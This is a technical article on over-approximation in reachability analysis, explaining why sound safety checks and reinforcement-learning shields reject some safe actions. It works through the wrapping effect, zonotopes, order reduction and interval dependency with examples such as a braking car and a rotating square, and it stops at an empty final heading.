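# Over-approximation in reachability analysis and state abstraction: why safety checks reject safe actions

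## Why a sound safety check can reject a safe action

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can reach from given starting conditions. Engineers use it to prove, before a vehicle, robot or medical pump acts, that it cannot reach a forbidden state. The method grew out of model checking, a technique from the early 1980s for systems with discrete states, such as digital circuits, and researchers extended it to systems that move continuously in the 1990s. For most practical systems, nobody can compute the exact set of reachable states, so the analysis uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no forbidden states, the action is safe. But the larger set may include forbidden states that the system cannot actually reach, so the check sometimes rejects a safe action.

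### States, disturbances and reachable sets

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes its future. For a car on a straight road these are position and speed. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, usually a differential equation. A disturbance is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as wind or a slippery patch of road; the analyst does not know its value in advance but assumes that it stays within stated bounds. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, write all this as

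ẋ(t) = f(x(t), w(t)), with w(t) ∈ W,

where x is the state, w the disturbance and W the set of values it may take. The reachable set at time t contains every state that the system can be in at that moment, for some starting state in a given initial set and some disturbance that keeps within W. The union of these sets over all times from 0 to T is the reachable set over a period, which many authors call the reachable tube. Safety checks usually need the tube. A drone that is clear of a pole after one second and clear of it again after two may have flown through it in between.

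The unsafe set contains the states that must never occur, such as all positions beyond a wall. Verifiers and shields both compare this set with the reachable set. A verifier checks a whole controller, usually before it is used. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes formal verification as proving that an existing program satisfies a specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour. A shield checks single actions while the system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Its shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

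A check is sound if it never passes anything that is unsafe under its model. Simulation is not sound, however many runs it uses, because the runs can miss unsafe behavior. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system with four modes of operation from 5,000 random starting points, and one mode appeared in only six runs. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. A check can avoid such misses by using an over-approximation, a computed set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, the true set inside it does not either.

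### A car and a wall

A car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes give a steady deceleration of 5 m/s². Once it starts braking, it stops in 2 s and travels v²/(2a) = 100/10 = 10 m.

Suppose the checking program lacks this formula and works in time steps of 0.4 s, using the speed at the start of each step as an upper bound for the whole step. The five steps begin at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 m/s, so the program calculates a stopping distance of (10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2) × 0.4 = 12 m. This bound is sound because each step overestimates the distance the car travels, but it is 2 m longer than the actual stopping distance.

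Suppose an agent asks to drive a little further. The check approves the action if more than 12 m would remain to the wall at the point where the car would then have to start braking, and correctly rejects it if less than 10 m would remain. Between 10 m and 12 m, the check rejects the action even though the car would stop in time. Rejecting an action that is safe under the stated model is called a false rejection.

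Steps of 0.2 s reduce the computed distance to 11 m, and steps of 0.1 s reduce it to 10.5 m. The excess is vh/2 for a step of length h, so halving the step length halves the excess but doubles the number of steps. At 10 m/s the car covers the 2 m excess in a fifth of a second. That hardly matters on an open road, but it matters a good deal in a car park, or when the excess grows with the length of the prediction, as it can when the program encloses each intermediate result in a simple shape such as a zonotope (a centrally symmetric polytope).

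### Why the exact set is generally unavailable

Unlike the car, most systems have no such formula. Chen and Sankaranarayanan define the general problem as deciding whether any trajectory of a system leads from a given set of starting states into an unsafe set within a time horizon. For many classes of system this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every member of the class in a finite number of steps. It is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes (as in a heating system with a thermostat), when the state has three or more variables, even if each region of the state space prescribes only a constant velocity. It is also undecidable for nonlinear systems, even without switching.

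The classical proof that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems, which *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) retraces, encodes every computation of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, as a run of a hybrid system. An algorithm for reachability could then decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible. The same paper cites a result that undecidability persists for "robust" hybrid systems, which must treat all sufficiently similar runs alike, so the difficulty does not come only from assuming perfect accuracy, which no physical machine has. Limiting time helps only in part. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that the time-limited question is decidable for a class of hybrid systems whose variables never decrease, but undecidable once both positive and negative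 rates are allowed.

These results apply to whole classes of systems and do not explain why a particular check is off by 2 m. For a particular system, the obstacle is more often the amount of computation required. *BURNS* (2025) calls exact analysis typically intractable for anything more complex than linear or affine systems. In those systems, the rates of change depend on the state through fixed coefficients, plus at most a constant. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, hold that even linear systems with uncertain inputs allow an exact result only in rare special cases. Althoff and colleagues give an example in which decidability depends on the inputs. For linear systems that move in discrete time steps, reachability is decidable if the inputs are unconstrained and undecidable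 if they must come from a finite collection of affine subspaces (points, lines, planes and their counterparts in higher dimensions).

When safety is undecidable for a class of systems, a check that always finishes and never passes an unsafe system must fail to approve some safe ones, since otherwise it would decide safety for the whole class. Undecidability does not determine how many safe systems the check fails to approve. According to Althoff and colleagues, methods that push sets forward through time can in principle become arbitrarily precise with smaller time steps and smaller starting sets. Most of the over-approximation in a given check can therefore be reduced by using more computing time.

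The computed reachable set must contain the true set, so it may err only by being too large. Serry and Reissig (2021), in *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems*, insist that tests against unsafe regions need over-approximations "and not … mere approximations". They criticise some ellipsoid-based methods for solving equations numerically while ignoring rounding and truncation errors, since the result may fail to contain the true set. A set that is a few centimetres too small can hide a collision, while one that is too large by the same amount can at worst cause the check to reject a safe action. They add that the sets should be as precise as possible, to avoid excessive conservatism.

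### Three verdicts, and why a shield has only two answers

Comparing a computed set with the unsafe set can prove safety, prove a violation, or leave the case undecided. Safety is proved when the over-approximation does not intersect the unsafe set. Proving a violation requires either a concrete trajectory that enters the unsafe set or an inner approximation (a set guaranteed to lie within the true reachable set) that intersects it. The case is undecided if the over-approximation intersects the unsafe set and no such evidence exists.

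Chen and Sankaranarayanan's survey describes an analysis of two settings of an automated insulin pump for patients with type-1 diabetes. The analysis proved that blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl over 24 hours with one setting, but could not establish that bound for the other. This failure does not show that a patient on the second setting would ever exceed 260 mg/dl, because an over-approximation alone cannot provide a counterexample.

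Resolving an inconclusive safety check can take far longer than reporting that it is inconclusive. Wetzlinger and colleagues ran their method on a benchmark that models part of the International Space Station and violates its specification. The method took 10 s and four rounds of refinement to prove the violation. They quote a time of 0.072 s for the established tool CORA on the same benchmark, but CORA only had to report that it could not verify the specification.

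An engineer who gets an undecided result from a verifier can run it again overnight with finer settings. A shield has no such leisure, because the next action is due within a fraction of a second. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, capture its position in a function φ(s, a) of the state s and the proposed action a, which equals 1 if the pair is "verified safe" and 0 otherwise. The function has no third value. "Undecided" therefore counts as "no", and the actions that the shield permits form a subset of those that are safe:

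A_φ(s) ⊆ A_s(s) ⊆ A.

Here A is the set of all actions, A_s(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, and A_φ(s) is the set of verified actions. The false rejections are the actions in A_s(s) that are missing from A_φ(s). Counting "undecided" as "yes" would recover them but give up soundness, because some undecided actions are dangerous and the computed set does not show which. For example, if the computed stopping distance is 12 m, the computed set overlaps the wall for requests made 11 m and 9 m away, but only the request at 9 m would end in a crash.

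When a safety check rejects an action, the system must still have a safe one to take. Krasowski and colleagues show that a system that starts in a verified state always has a further sequence of verified actions to the end of the episode. In practice, this is often a prepared fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, which the system uses when the shield can certify nothing else. False rejections therefore reduce performance but do not endanger anyone, at least under the model.

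### Errors outward and errors inward

A forward reachable set describes where the system may end up. Many shields also rely on the set of states from which the controller can still keep the system safe. For the car, these are all combinations of distance d and speed v with d > v²/10. A program that stores an approximation of this set must approximate it from inside, leaving out every doubtful state, because a single wrongly included state could lead the shield to allow a fatal action.

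Such an approximation can be exact in one place and loose in another. For example, for speeds up to 10 m/s, the simple rule d > v, with d in metres and v in metres per second, lies wholly within the true region. At 10 m/s it requires exactly the 10 m that the car needs, but at 5 m/s it requires 5 m when 2.5 m would be enough.

Both errors can affect the same check. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues computed a control invariant set beforehand, which is a region that the controller can keep the system in. At run time they tested whether all the states that an action might lead to lay inside it. An outward error enlarges the set of predicted states, and an inward error shrinks the region that must contain them. If the program overstates by half a metre how far the next action carries the car towards a wall, and the stored region starts 2 m too far from that wall, the agent loses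 2.5 m of space that it could have used safely.

Whether a set computed backwards in time needs an outer or an inner approximation depends on which states it collects. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) treats both cases over a period of time. It computes an outer approximation of the states that cannot avoid entering a target, which are the relevant states if the target is a crash. If the target is a parking bay, the relevant states are those that a controller can steer into it, and for these the paper computes an inner approximation.

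The choice between forward and backward analysis also depends on who controls the inputs. Mitchell (2006), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, found that any forward or backward construction works if the inputs are chosen to make the system unsafe, but only the backward reachable tube always gives the right answer if they are chosen to keep it safe. With a fixed fallback manoeuvre, the controller has no choice to make and the disturbance is the only input left, which is one reason forward sets suit shields that have such a manoeuvre ready.

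### Three causes of caution

A safety check can reject a harmless action even when its computation is exact. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Their shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 litres would reach the limit. Often some water would flow out in that time and the tank would stay below 100 litres. The refusal is still correct under the model, so an exact computation would also forbid opening the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the finite model of the environment they give it.

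If the outflow never really falls to zero, the check rejects the action because its disturbance bounds are wider than reality, and the remedy is better measurement. But the bounds can only be narrowed so far. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover both the randomness of the real system and the designers' ignorance about it, and Althoff and colleagues describe reachset conformance checking, which tests whether the model's reachable sets capture all recorded behaviour of the real system. Where other people are involved, designers often weaken the specification as well. Under "legal safety", for example, an inevitable collision that another driver causes does not count as a violation.

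The choice of fallback manoeuvre can also cause false rejections. A shield that checks each action followed by gentle braking will reject some actions that would be safe if followed by hard braking or a swerve into a free lane. These rejections are false because a safe continuation exists, but the computation may be exact. The term "excess conservatism" is best kept for conservatism that comes from imprecise computation.

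The three causes look the same if you see only the check's result. Each car below needs 12 m according to its check. The columns show the new distance when only one thing is changed.

| Source of the 12 m | Halve the time step | Assume the full 5 m/s² is always available | Brake as hard as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.4 s | 11 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| Very fine steps, but the model allows for brakes as weak as 4.17 m/s² | 12 m | 10 m | 12 m |
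| Very fine steps, but the fallback brakes at only 4.17 m/s² | 12 m | 12 m | 10 m |

The change in the middle column is legitimate only if records of the real brakes support it; otherwise it buys permissiveness with soundness.

Real checks usually over-approximate for several reasons at once. A car whose model allows for the weak brakes and whose program takes steps of 0.4 s gets a figure of 14 m, and the two contributions add, with 2 m coming from the bounds and 2 m from the steps. In nonlinear systems the contributions often don't add this way, because the error of a set computation depends on the size of the sets as well as the time step, and wider disturbance bounds produce larger sets. Narrowing the bounds therefore also removes some computational error, so an experimenter who narrows them first will attribute to the bounds part of the improvement that a finer computation would have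 produced.

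## The wrapping effect: how enclosure errors grow from step to step

In the braking example, halving the time step halved the excess. In systems with two or more state variables, a shorter step can increase the excess because of the wrapping effect. The program encloses the result of each step in a simple shape and starts the next step from that shape, so it carries forward every state the shape added. Researchers first observed the effect in the early 1960s, when they began to solve differential equations with interval arithmetic, which calculates with lower and upper bounds instead of single numbers. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, recalls that interval methods then gained a reputation for exponential overestimation.

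### A square that turns

A weight on a frictionless spring has two state variables, position and velocity. In suitable units, the pair moves around a circle at constant speed and returns to its starting point after each period. Ramon Moore, whose work in the 1960s founded modern interval analysis, used this motion to illustrate the wrapping effect. *A Parallelotope Method for Hybrid System Simulation* (Goldsztejn and Ishii, 2016) reproduces his figure.

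Suppose the starting state lies somewhere in a square with −w ≤ x ≤ w and −w ≤ y ≤ w. A turn by the angle θ takes the point (x, y) to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

After the turn, the largest value of either coordinate over the square is w(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), reached at a corner. The true set is still a square of the original size, but tilted. The smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes is wider than the original square by the factor |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This box adds four triangles that the system cannot reach, and the next turn rotates them along with the true set.

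Over one full turn the true set returns exactly to its start, while the boxes grow as follows.

| Steps per turn | Angle per step | Growth per step | Width after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.307 | 72 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.176 | 178 |
| 64 | 5.625° | 1.093 | 300 |
| towards infinity | towards 0° | towards 1 | towards 535 |

The last row holds because cos θ + sin θ is close to 1 + θ for small angles (in radians). With n steps per turn, θ = 2π/n, and (1 + 2π/n)ⁿ tends to e^(2π), about 535, as n grows.

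Shorter steps helped the car because halving the step cut the excess per step to a quarter, which more than made up for doubling the number of steps. For the square, going from 8 steps to 16 would leave the total growth unchanged if the growth per step fell from 41% to 19%, but it falls only to 31%. An engineer who responds to a false rejection here by shortening the time step, the natural thing to try, gets a worse result.

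With 16 steps per period, an uncertainty of ±1 cm in the weight's position (and the equivalent in velocity) grows to ±72 cm after one period and about ±52 m after two. If there is an obstacle 1 m beyond the furthest point of the swing, the check rejects the motion during the second period, even though it is identical to the first. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov note in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (2005) that for some problems such overestimation makes the integration break down.

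The boxes can grow even when friction shrinks the true set. Suppose the true set shrinks by a fifth during each eighth of a turn, so that a full turn leaves it with 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its original width. The boxes grow by a factor of 0.8 × 1.414 = 1.13 per step and end the turn 2.7 times as wide as they began. Kühn's general rule is that when a linear map T acts n times, with enclosures of one fixed shape, the enclosure exceeds the true set by the factor ‖T‖ⁿ/‖Tⁿ‖. The norm ‖T‖ measures how much T can enlarge that shape. The numerator compounds the worst enlargement at each step, whereas the denominator measures the enlargement over all the steps together. For a rotation, the numerator grows without limit while the denominator stays near 1.

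### Coordinates that turn with the system

One remedy is to rotate the box along with the set it encloses. Moore proposed coordinates that move along the trajectory, and according to Goldsztejn and Ishii, most enclosure methods for differential equations now implement this idea. The enclosure is then a parallelotope, a box with slanted axes (in the plane, a parallelogram). Under a pure rotation, its axes turn with the square, so the excess disappears.

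Other motions can stretch the parallelotope until its edges are almost parallel, and a small error can then greatly enlarge the enclosure. For example, a parallelogram might consist of all sums of the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. A rounding error or disturbance of ±0.01 in the vertical direction can add the vector (0, 0.01), which equals the second vector minus the first. To enclose the result using the same edge directions, both factors must range from −2 to 2, so an error of 0.01 doubles the length of the enclosure.

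Rudolf Lohner's 1988 method avoids such slivers by keeping the axes at right angles. It factors each step's matrix into a rotation and a triangular matrix (a QR decomposition) and takes the new axes from the rotation. Goldsztejn and Ishii combine the two approaches. Their program lets the axes follow the motion until the condition number, which measures how close the edges are to parallel, exceeds 100, then makes the axes perpendicular again.

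Kühn regarded Lohner's method as the best general-purpose one then available, but he constructed a simple case in which it fails. Six maps of the plane are applied in turn: a shear along the x-axis, its reverse, a stretch by two along the x-axis, a shear along the y-axis, its reverse, and a compression that undoes the stretch. After these six steps every point is back where it started, but Lohner's rectangle is twice as large. Its size therefore grows like 2^(n/6) over n steps, making it about 10⁵⁰ times too large after 1,000 steps.

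### Disturbances, sums of sets and zonotopes

So far nothing has pushed the system from outside. With a disturbance, a linear system moves in two stages during each step. A fixed matrix Φ multiplies the state, and then the effect of the disturbance is added. For sets this gives the recurrence

Ω(k+1) = ΦΩ(k) ⊕ V.

Ω(k) is the reachable set after k steps, ΦΩ(k) contains Φx for every x in Ω(k), and V contains every effect that the disturbance can have in one step. The sign ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each set:

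A ⊕ B = {a + b : a ∈ A, b ∈ B}.

The Minkowski sum of two upright squares is a larger upright square, but the sum of an upright square and one tilted by 45° is an octagon. Each further step that adds a square at a new angle can create more corners.

In many dimensions, the set soon has too many corners to handle. According to *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006), it can have more than (2n)^(d−1)/√d corners after n − 1 steps in d dimensions. For ten state variables and n = 100, that is over 10²⁰. The usual solution was to enclose the result of every step in a shape of limited complexity, such as a box. Each step then takes a constant amount of computation, but the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as it did for the square.

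Zonotopes postpone this problem. A zonotope consists of a centre c and vectors g₁, …, g_p, called generators:

Z = {c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p : each αᵢ between −1 and 1}.

An upright square has the generators (w, 0) and (0, w). Multiplying every point of a zonotope by a matrix M gives Mc + α₁Mg₁ + … + α_p Mg_p, so the result is also a zonotope, with centre Mc and generators Mgᵢ. To add two zonotopes, the program adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. Both operations are exact, so the turning square becomes a tilted square and the octagon becomes a zonotope with four generators, without any enclosure.

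The list of generators grows with each step, however. If V is a box in ten dimensions, it adds ten generators per step, so after 1,000 steps the list holds 10,000 in addition to those of the starting set. The next step multiplies them all by Φ. Kühn calculates that the total work grows with the square of the number of steps, and he considers this acceptable only for short runs.

Programs therefore use order reduction, which replaces many generators with a few. The order of a zonotope is the number of its generators divided by the dimension. A common method by Antoine Girard ranks generators by the sum of their absolute entries minus the largest absolute entry. This difference is zero for a generator parallel to an axis, and a box can replace generators with low values with little loss. The program keeps the high-ranking generators and replaces the rest with the smallest axis-aligned box that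 contains their sum.

For example, the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) describe a square standing on one corner. Reducing them to order 1 gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), an upright square with twice the area. Althoff and Frehse point out in *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* that this reduction is tight along the axes. Both squares reach from −2 to 2 in each coordinate, so a safety check against a wall parallel to an axis gives the same result for both. The added area is all in the corners of the upright square. If the next step rotates the set by 45°, those corners point along the axes and the wrapping effect returns.

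How fast the wrapping effect returns depends on which generators the program merges and how often. Kühn grouped the generators into m blocks, each with as many generators as there are dimensions. With two blocks, a program that always merges the smallest one merges each block every second step on average, and the error grows exponentially again. His cascade reduction instead merges small blocks at most steps and merges a large block only when the accumulated small ones have reached its size. He proved that the overestimation after n steps then grows no faster than exp(c·n^(1/m)), with c depending on m, provided that no sequence of steps stretches the state beyond a fixed limit. With m = 3 and 1,000 steps, n^(1/m) is 10 instead of 1,000.

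Kühn tested the cascade on the six maps for which Lohner's rectangle fails, adding an error of 10⁻¹⁰ at every step. With ten blocks, the radius grew over 1,000 steps only as fast as these added errors alone made unavoidable, and he could see no overestimation on the graph. Another test followed a periodic orbit of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, for 933 steps. Adding blocks beyond a small number made no difference there, because the orbit is unstable and the true set itself grows, which no choice of enclosure can prevent.

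### Approximating only what is never multiplied again

Le Guernic and colleagues found a way to avoid wrapping entirely for a large class of linear systems. They trace it to the mixing of two operations in the recurrence. The Minkowski sum makes sets more complicated and so forces the program to approximate, and multiplication by Φ then carries the approximation error into later steps. Writing out the first few steps shows that the two can be kept apart:

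Ω(1) = ΦΩ(0) ⊕ V

Ω(2) = Φ²Ω(0) ⊕ ΦV ⊕ V

Ω(3) = Φ³Ω(0) ⊕ Φ²V ⊕ ΦV ⊕ V

Each line has the same disturbance terms as the line before, plus one new term. The program therefore keeps three sets:

- X(k) = ΦX(k−1), starting from X(0) = Ω(0). It describes where the starting states would go without any disturbance.
- P(k) = ΦP(k−1), starting from P(0) = V. It describes what a disturbance in a single step has turned into k steps later.
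- S(k) = S(k−1) ⊕ P(k−1), starting from the origin alone. It collects all the disturbance terms.

The reachable set is Ω(k) = X(k) ⊕ S(k). The program multiplies X and P by Φ at every step and adds nothing to them, so they keep the same number of generators and need no approximation. S becomes more complicated because the program adds a new term P(k−1) to it at each step. The program can replace each new term by a box before adding it, and since it never multiplies S, later steps don't enlarge that box's error.

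With boxes, the result is the best possible, because the smallest box around A plus the smallest box around B equals the smallest box around A ⊕ B. At every step, the program therefore gets the same box it would get by computing the true set first and enclosing it once.

If the square starts with half-width 1 and turns by 45° per step, and a disturbance adds an upright square of half-width 0.1 each time, enclosing every step in a box gives a half-width of 19.6 after one full turn (eight steps) and 318 after two. The reordered calculation gives 1.97 and 2.93, which match the extent of the true set.

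Le Guernic and colleagues measured both variants of their algorithm over 100 steps, one keeping the exact zonotopes and the other replacing the disturbance terms with boxes.

| State variables | Time, exact | Time, boxes | Memory, exact | Memory, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 s | 0.07 s | 1.72 MB | 0.25 MB |
| 100 | 8.43 s | 8.08 s | 33.7 MB | 0.98 MB |
| 200 | 136 s | 131 s | 133 MB | 3.69 MB |

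The boxes save memory but hardly any time, because most of the computation in both variants is multiplying X and P by Φ. The time this takes grows with the cube of the dimension but only linearly with the number of steps. Most of the improvement over the older methods therefore comes from the reordering, and an analyst with enough memory does not need to approximate at this stage.

The verifier by Wetzlinger and colleagues, described in the previous section, applies order reduction only to the accumulated disturbance set S. Each reduction adds some error, but no later step amplifies it. Girard and Le Guernic (2008), in *Efficient reachability analysis for linear systems using support functions*, extended the approach to any closed, bounded, convex starting and disturbance sets. A support function gives how far a set extends in each direction. To find how far ΦX extends in a direction, the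 program multiplies the direction by the transpose of Φ and evaluates the support function of X at the result, so it never constructs the intermediate sets. However, the method gives the set's extent only in the directions tested, and the number of directions needed for a given precision rises exponentially with the dimension.

In *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018), Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues split the state into small groups of variables and analysed a system with more than 10,000 variables, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. They report only modest losses in accuracy.

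### Where the reordering stops working

The three sequences rely on Φ and V being the same at every step. The disturbance itself may change as erratically as it likes within V; it is the bounds that must stay fixed. Suppose they do not, as for a drone that climbs into stronger wind, and let V₀, V₁ and V₂ be the disturbance sets of the first three steps. Then

Ω(3) = Φ³Ω(0) ⊕ Φ²V₀ ⊕ ΦV₁ ⊕ V₂.

At the next step, V₀ must be multiplied by Φ³, V₁ by Φ² and V₂ by Φ. None of the old disturbance terms can be reused, so the program must store them all and multiply each one again at every step. Over 1,000 steps, this takes about 500,000 set multiplications instead of 1,000. Multiplying the running total by Φ would take far less computation, but it would bring back the mixture of sums and products that causes wrapping. A third option is to use one set V large enough for all the steps. The calculation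 is then as fast and as tight as before, but the model includes stronger wind near the ground than the drone will meet, which makes the check more cautious. A known input that varies over time avoids this difficulty because it only shifts the set. Wetzlinger and colleagues call that extension straightforward.

A change in the dynamics has a similar effect. When a hybrid system switches modes, the whole set reached so far, including S, becomes the starting set of the new mode. A new matrix then multiplies this set and turns any boxes in S. One switch causes one round of wrapping, which may be tolerable, but with frequent switches the errors grow more as they do in the step-by-step method. Althoff and Frehse add that existing algorithms based on support functions do not scale when the dynamics change. They propose using zonotopes for the disturbance part and support functions for the part that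 comes from the starting set. Nonlinear systems are harder because most methods use a new linear approximation at each step.

If the matrix itself is uncertain, even X and P cannot be computed exactly. In *Analyzing Reachability of Linear Dynamic Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, Althoff, Krogh and Stursberg treat this case by multiplying the whole previous set by a set of possible matrices at each step. Their method handles 100 state variables in a few minutes, but they acknowledge that the wrapping effect makes it hard to keep the enclosure tight.

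### The time between the steps

The analysis above covers the state only at the end of each step, but a safety check usually needs to cover the whole period. In *Conservative Time Discretization*, Forets and Schilling (2021) observe that the leading algorithms for linear systems are no longer subject to the wrapping effect, so their precision depends mainly on how well they cover the first step. The set that covers this step replaces Ω(0), and the recurrence carries it forward through the remaining time intervals.

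Most methods build the first set in the same way. They compute where the starting set X₀ goes in one step of length δ, and take the convex hull of X₀ and its image, that is, all straight lines between points of the two. That would be enough if trajectories were straight. Since they curve, the method then widens the hull. One of the six methods that Forets and Schilling compare widens it, for a system without disturbances, by

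ε = (e^(‖A‖δ) − 1 − ‖A‖δ) · ‖X₀‖

in every direction, where A is the matrix of the differential equation and ‖X₀‖ the largest coordinate, ignoring signs, of any starting state.

For the weight on the spring, starting exactly at the point (1, 0), ‖A‖ and ‖X₀‖ both equal 1. With 16 steps per turn, δ is 0.393 and the method widens the hull by 0.088, while the true path, an arc of a circle, departs from the straight line by at most 0.019. With 32 steps per turn, the widening is 0.021 and the departure at most 0.005, so halving the step cuts the widening to about a quarter. In a wrapping-free method, later steps only rotate the first set and don't enclose it again. Shorter steps therefore improve precision, as they did for the car, and the only drawback is more computing time. In a method that encloses every step in a box, shorter steps reduce the error between steps but increase the wrapping.

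Some error remains however carefully the method widens the hull, because the first set is convex and a curved path is not, and this error grows with the length of the step. Forets and Schilling describe a compromise for cases where short steps throughout would require too much computation. The program divides only the first step, for instance into ten parts, computes a tight set for each part, and uses the convex hull of all ten as the first set of the long calculation.

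They also correct a loss unrelated to curvature. Several methods use only the norm of the inputs, and a constant push of known size a has the same norm as an unknown push anywhere between −a and a. These methods therefore treat gravity as a force that might point upwards. They fix this by making the constant part of the input an additional state variable that never changes, so that only the uncertain part remains in the input set. This adds one dimension, and in their example of an oscillator under a constant force it gives a visibly smaller first set.

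## Forgotten dependencies and linearisation error

A computed set can become too large within a single step, before the program carries any enclosure forward, when a formula uses the same quantity more than once. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) describes this as the dependency problem, in which the usual bounding methods treat each appearance of a variable as a separate variable that can take its own value.

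### One variable counted twice

For x between 0 and 1, the largest value of x(1 − x) is 1/4, at x = 1/2, so the true range is [0, 1/4]. Interval arithmetic bounds both x and 1 − x by [0, 1], then multiplies the two intervals and gets [0, 1]. To reach the upper bound of 1, x would have to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second.

The *Interval dependency* page in the manual for PyUncertainNumber, a software library for uncertain quantities, compares three ways of writing this function. They are equal in ordinary algebra, but interval arithmetic gives different bounds for each.

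| Formula | Computed bounds for x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|
| x − x² | [−1, 1] |
| x(1 − x) | [0, 1] |
| 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² | [0, 1/4] |

The last formula contains x only once, and its bounds are exact. Ramon Moore proved that this holds generally. Walster gives the conditions in *Moore’s Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*: the expression must be rational, it must not divide by zero, and each interval variable must occur at most once.

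Wrapping does not cause the error in this example, because there is only one variable, an interval describes its range exactly, and there is no second step. Wrapping and the dependency error are related, since a box around a tilted square also discards a relation, in that case between position and velocity. But rotating the coordinates would not reduce the error for x(1 − x), whereas rewriting the formula does.

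The way a formula is written can decide whether a proof succeeds. Harapanahalli and colleagues want to show that the trajectories of a controlled system draw together, which requires a certain quantity never to be positive. For a system with one state variable, they compare two equivalent expressions for it:

Θ²J + JΘ² + ΘΘ̇ + Θ̇Θ + 2cΘ² and 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)).

Here Θ sets the scale for measuring distance, Θ̇ is its rate of change, J is the slope of the dynamics and c is the required rate of convergence. With Θ in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5], J in [−1, 1] and c = 0.5, the first expression gives [−5.75, 1.5] and the second gives [−5, 0]. Only the second proves the claim. Its bounds are exact even though Θ still appears twice, so a repeated variable does not always loosen the bounds.

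### A stabilising controller that looks unstable

Feedback repeats the state variable by design, because the current state affects the next state both directly and through the controller, which uses the current state to choose the input.

Let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and let the controller steer half of that distance back at each step:

x⁺ = x + u, with u = −0.5x,

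where x⁺ is the next state. Substituting the second formula into the first gives x⁺ = 0.5x, so the true set halves at every step. A program that handles the controller separately starts with x in [−r, r], computes that u lies in [−0.5r, 0.5r], and adds the two ranges. The result is [−1.5r, 1.5r].

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed bound (m) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
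| True bound (m) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

After five steps the car is within about 3 cm of the centre, but the check computes that it could be up to 7.6 m away and rejects the controller. The computed bound includes a car that is a metre to the left and steers further left, which this controller never does. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) says that methods which compute bounds this way essentially treat the controller as an adversary. It also says that they are fast and work for many kinds of system, which explains why people use them.

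Even when the controller has no simple formula, as with a neural network, a program can keep part of the relation. Suppose it can prove that u = −0.5x + e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1. Only e is then treated as independent of x, so the bound follows r⁺ = 0.5r + 0.1 and settles at 0.2 m. Jafarpour and colleagues use linear bounds of this kind to capture the first-order interaction between system and controller, and apply their method to examples with up to 200 state variables.

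Only some set representations can store such relations. In a zonotope, the car's position is αr for some factor α between −1 and 1, and the steering input is −0.5αr with the same α, so a program that tracks the shared factor gets 0.5αr for the sum. A plain interval has no such factors and cannot store the relation. Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2020), in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, give a test for whether an operation keeps the relation. They write each point of the interval [−1, 3] as a weighted average of its ends, so the point 2 has the weights 1/4 and 3/4. Doubling the interval gives [−2, 6], where the same weights give 4, the correct result. Applying 2x² gives [0, 18], where the same weights give 13.5 instead of 8.

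The interval [0, 18] is still the exact range of 2x². A program can therefore lose a dependency without any visible error at that point. The excess appears later, when the program combines the result with another quantity that depends on x.

### Replacing a curve with a line and an error

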